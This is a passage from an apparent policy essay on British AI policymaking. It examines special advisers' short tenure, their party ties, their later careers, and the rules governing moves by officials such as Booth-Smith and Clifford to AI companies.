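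Backbenchers get much less. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to de Zoete in September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. The MPs then published their list of gaps and warned that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". AISI's directors told Burnham much the same thing 11 days later. Two of his guardrails, on incident reports and independent checks, resemble the committee's headings. But the committee was concerned with gaps in British law, and Burnham responded with a plan for an international agreement.

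Winning an election on a promise doesn't guarantee that the party will keep it either. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging the party to deliver it.

### Who proposes, decides, delivers and lasts

Proposals were the most plentiful contribution. Think tanks and personally appointed advisers left the clearest record of making them, but several people had reached similar ideas on AISI and on human control of AI at about the same time. Removing any one of them would probably have changed the wording more than the outcome, though Clifford's headhunting team is a likely exception.

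Only ministers decide policy, and the Prime Minister has taken the biggest decisions on AI himself. Of the non-ministers in these cases, Vallance and AISI's directors seem to have had the best access to Burnham, and they got it without being special advisers.

Officials put policy into practice, and they also stay in government longest. Ilott has worked on AI under three prime ministers from two parties. But an official must serve each government's policy, so a long career doesn't guarantee that the official's own views have lasting influence. A think-tank researcher can keep arguing in public for incident reporting whoever is in power, but needs a minister to want it and an official to draft it.

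## Short tenure, party ties and later careers

The usual argument for working in politics instead of the civil service is that politicians make the decisions, so working at their side should achieve more than preparing their papers. People who make this argument tend to concede that this kind of power doesn't last long. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact, called the path "very high-potential" but also "high-risk" in an old career profile, *Party politics*. It thought the risk worth taking for anyone well suited to the path, because the few people who get far in politics can have so much influence. It also warned that a failed political career leaves fewer options than most, because the experience may be useful mainly in politics and policy.

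The value of the gamble depends partly on how long the influence lasts, and for special advisers there are figures.

### How long special advisers stay

According to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learnt from 14 years of Conservative special advisers*, an average of 72.7% of special advisers stayed in their role for a year between 2010 and 2014, compared with 35.5% between 2015 and 2020.

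These rates imply an expected length of service if an adviser has the same chance, r, of staying on each year, however long they have served. Everyone serves a first year, a share r serves a second, a share r² a third, and so on, so the expected tenure in years is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). This is about 3.7 years at the earlier rate and 1.6 years at the later one.

Even these estimates are too high, because the formula counts the year in which an adviser leaves as a full year. If advisers can leave at any time, with a constant risk of leaving, the expected tenure is 1/(−ln r), or about 3.1 years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later one.

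The data also have gaps, because they come from snapshots that the government publishes at least once a year. Anyone who joined and left between two snapshots is missing, as are the advisers appointed under Liz Truss. These gaps make tenure look longer than it was. Name changes have the opposite effect, because an adviser who changed their name looks like one who left.

The chance of staying was not constant either. *Special advisers and the Johnson government* (Durrant, Blacklaws and Zodgekar, 2020) found that departures peaked after elections and changes of prime minister. The years from 2015 to 2020 included three elections and two changes of prime minister, so the later rate may understate how many advisers would stay in a calmer period.

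But the difference matters for anyone with a slow project. An adviser has a 53% chance of being in the same role after two years at the earlier rate, and a 13% chance at the later rate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal for AI incident reporting, for example, is still not law more than two years after it came out. Most advisers who took it up at the start would have left by now.

Some special advisers who leave a role stay in government. Of the 109 in post in December 2019, Durrant and colleagues found that 58 had joined government in the previous 12 months and another 21 had moved from a different government job. That leaves at most 30 who had been in the same job for a year. The 21 who moved still advised a minister, but often on a new subject. An adviser who followed Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary, to the business department in 2025 would have lost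 most of the AI brief despite staying in government.

Officials also change jobs often. Durrant and colleagues reported that at least 10% of special advisers had left government each year since 2011, and that this was lower than turnover in the wider civil service. But the finding is six years old, and the wider civil service includes jobcentre staff and prison officers, whose careers are a poor guide to those of senior AI officials. Officials who change jobs have also usually applied for the new one, whereas a special adviser can lose theirs overnight because the Prime Minister has sacked their minister.

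### When Starmer left

The Cabinet Office counted a record 159 special advisers on 31 March 2026, up from 130 a year earlier and 63 in June 2010. Starmer had 54, and Kendall had five at DSIT. Advisers' salaries ranged from £47,525 to £160,000. Kirsty Innes, the DSIT adviser whose old posts on copyright had caused a row, earned between £90,000 and £94,999.

Less than four months later, on 20 July, Burnham replaced Starmer, which ended the contracts of Starmer's advisers. Kendall left DSIT the same day, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026), so her advisers' contracts ended too. Innes had been in the job for less than a year. Ollie Ilott and Jade Leung, who were not special advisers, kept working on AI.

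Advisers in other departments also had an anxious week. Some 82 ministers took new roles, 24 of them entering government for the first time, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. The Institute also noted that another reshuffle ten months earlier had left half of all ministers in new jobs.

However, *Who's Who In Andy Burnham's No 10?* (Rodgers, 2026) named at least nine of Starmer's 54 advisers who still had government jobs in early September. Jonathan Powell remained national security adviser. Graeme Cooke rose from policy adviser to head of the No 10 policy unit, and Harvey Redgrave, its previous head, stayed on as an adviser on crime, migration and other subjects. Varun Chandra remained chief business adviser, although one source called him the "least Andy person you'll meet". The policy team changed less than other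 parts of No 10, but Rodgers noted that Burnham had been slower to hire there, so the continuity may not last.

Advisers who leave can return. Nick Williams left Starmer's No 10 after a quarrel with Morgan McSweeney, then Starmer's chief of staff, and came back under Burnham as an adviser to Louise Haigh. The expected tenure of one or two years is therefore best read as the length of a single job. People with good party contacts may hold several in succession, though they can't count on working on the same subject each time.

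Promotion is less common. McAlary's *Labour's special advisers* quotes Salma Shah, a former Home Office adviser, as saying that "there is no progression in this job". Grace Pritchard is an exception. She went from junior adviser at the energy department in March to the Prime Minister's spokesperson by September, after impressing Burnham's team during a secondment to his by-election campaign. An AI specialist who stayed in their department reading submissions would not have had that opportunity.

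### The time left for long-term work

Advisers' short tenure matters more because urgent issues take up time they could spend on longer-term policy. Robert Ede, a former special adviser to the health secretary, planned to spend about a third of his time on longer-term questions, but a more experienced colleague laughed and called him "completely naive". Ede recalled in Policy Unstuck's *Call a SpAd a SpAd* that urgent issues took "little piranha bites" out of his day. Hannah Guerin, who advised several secretaries of state, suggested that new advisers keep a "not-to-do list" and set aside a few hours to decide what they want to achieve by the end of the year.

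Neither was talking about AI, and the newsletter interviewed only a handful of people. But their accounts fit what is known about how many papers advisers receive, and there is little reason to think DSIT's advisers were less busy. The department's secretary of state was also responsible for online safety, science funding and digital government, so an adviser who joined as an AI expert would have spent much of the week on other things.

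New advisers also have to learn the job. McAlary and Bryer noted in August 2026 that many first see how government works from the inside after they are appointed, and that Starmer's advisers had at times struggled with the role. If an adviser takes six months to learn the job and stays for 18, a third of their tenure has passed before they are fully useful.

James Nation, a former deputy director of the No 10 policy unit, told Policy Unstuck that the centre of government can act quickly when a problem needs a small pot of money, a simple change in regulation or a statement by the Prime Minister at the weekly Prime Minister's Questions. Changing a department's culture is harder, he said, because somebody has to keep up the pressure. If so, a special adviser working on AI would be well placed to get a minister to commission a review or drop an unpopular proposal, but would struggle to build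 something like AISI.

### Party ties

Party loyalty gets special advisers into government and can keep them out when another party wins. In 2024 Starmer's government drew criticism for using appointments by exception to bring people aligned with Labour into the civil service without open competition, rather than making them special advisers. The Institute for Government suggested that the government may have wanted to keep the number of special advisers below Sunak's. By March 2026, however, there were 159 in post, 31 more than Sunak had in March 2024.

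Under this arrangement, the appointee gains an official's powers and a job that can outlast the minister, but has to give up party work and be able to serve the next government just as well. Critics doubt that someone who has recently been helping a party can do this, and even an appointee who does it impeccably may have trouble persuading colleagues of their impartiality. Ministers of another party may then also trust the civil service's advice less.

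Some advisers move between the parties. Toby Lloyd advised Theresa May, a Conservative prime minister, and joined Starmer's No 10 to work on housing and infrastructure, according to Briefly's *Starmer accused of pushing out some of last progressive allies*. The Cabinet Office's list confirms that he was one of Starmer's special advisers by March 2026. Matt Clifford and Henry de Zoete both worked on AI for Conservative and Labour governments, though neither did so as a special adviser.

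Lloyd, Clifford and de Zoete all had specialist knowledge, which probably made it easier for a new government to overlook where they had worked before. They are also the people the other side wanted, and it may have turned away several others for each of them. Loyalty to one party rarely guarantees a long career in government either. The Institute for Government counts about 540 people who served as special advisers between 2010 and 2024, of whom only Sheridan Westlake lasted the full 14 years.

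It may have been unusually easy for advisers to change sides in AI policy, because Sunak founded AISI and Starmer kept it. If the parties came to disagree sharply about regulating AI companies, having argued one party's case could count much more against an adviser.

### Where special advisers go next

*Life after Whitehall* (2023), by Daniel Orchard, Athanassios Gouglas and Heath Pickering, provides the most detailed evidence on what special advisers do afterwards. The researchers took the names of 521 people who had served between 1997 and 2017 from official records, then used LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and similar sources to find each person's first job after government. The figures below come from the University of Exeter's *Most former SpAds become “shadow lobbyists” when they leave Whitehall*. The number entering policy advocacy is the total minus the other groups, and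 matches the university's reported 22%.

| Field | Job before government | First job after |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 222 | 106 |
| Corporate lobbying | 90 | 163 |
| Policy advocacy | 74 | 117 |
| Professions outside policy | 100 | 96 |
| Public service | 26 | 39 |

Corporate lobbying was the most common destination for former advisers, at 31%, and public service the least common, at 7%. Few advisers had come from public service, and slightly more went into it than had come from it, so the 7% is weak evidence that a special adviser's job is a poor start for a civil service career. The largest change from their previous work was a fall in the number working in politics. Advisers tended to return to the kind of work they had done before, and Labour advisers were less likely than Conservative or Liberal Democrat ones to become corporate lobbyists.

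The university's headline that "most" special advisers become lobbyists holds only if policy advocacy is counted along with corporate lobbying. Advocacy means pressing the case of an interest group, which would probably include working for a charity that campaigns for AI safety. Someone who became a special adviser to make AI safer might regard that job as a success.

Only 12 of the 521 became MPs as their first job after government, while 25 joined the House of Lords. The study leaves out anyone elected later, and Durrant and colleagues counted 26 former special advisers among the MPs sitting in 2020. That is a fair number of MPs but a small share of everyone who has been a special adviser, so 80,000 Hours was right to call the route a gamble.

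### Moves to AI companies

The study ends in 2017, before AI companies were hiring many people from Westminster. Liam Booth-Smith is the clearest recent case. He was Sunak's chief of staff, one of the most senior special advisers in government, and joined Anthropic, an American AI developer, in May 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted such moves, explained its reasoning in its *Advice Letter* (2025).

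Booth-Smith had attended one meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, in May 2023. He told the committee that he did not speak. The Cabinet Office confirmed that he had taken no part in decisions specific to Anthropic, and he got the job by answering an advertisement. The committee therefore saw only a limited risk that the job would look like a reward. It was more concerned about his contacts and barred him from any engagement with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left office.

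ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) gives May 2024 as the date Booth-Smith left. The Bennett School's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*, a Cambridge University profile, gives July and describes him as Anthropic's head of external affairs. Counting from either date, the restriction has now expired, little more than a year after he started the job. As a member of the House of Lords, he is still not allowed to do paid lobbying.

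James Lawson, another former Downing Street special adviser, joined Helsing, a German defence AI company, according to Prospect's *Where do politicians go when it is time to leave the stage?* (2025). AI companies also recruit people from other kinds of post. A separate ACOBA *Advice Letter* (2025) shows that Sunak himself sought clearance to become a senior adviser to Anthropic. Clifford, a former direct ministerial appointee, joined Anthropic in September 2026.

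Clifford's move caused the most trouble, because he was still chairing the public research agency ARIA. The science minister, Chris McDonald, told MPs in a letter that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August (McDonald (2026)). He was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The arrangement lasted four days after it became public. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

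The government had already changed who applies the rules for former special advisers. Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament that ACOBA had closed on 13 October 2025 and that the Civil Service Commission would now advise on the most senior officials and special advisers. The rules stayed the same, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*, although ministers asked the commission to review the rules for former officials. Lord Pickles, ACOBA's former chair, had called it "toothless" because it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice.

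According to the Civil Service Commission's *Update on interim arrangements for applications under the Business Appointment Rules*, only special advisers in the top pay band have to take their applications to the commission. In March 2026, nine of the 159 special advisers were in that band, eight in No 10 and one in the Treasury. None of DSIT's five advisers was in it. If one of them wanted to join an AI company, a department would handle the case, and the commission would see it only if it came up in an audit.

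The rules can also affect people who do not want to work for a company. They define lobbying as communicating with government to influence a decision in one's own interests or those of one's employer, which could include a think tank or a charity. A former special adviser could join an AI safety organisation the month after leaving office and still have to leave lobbying ministers to colleagues for two years.
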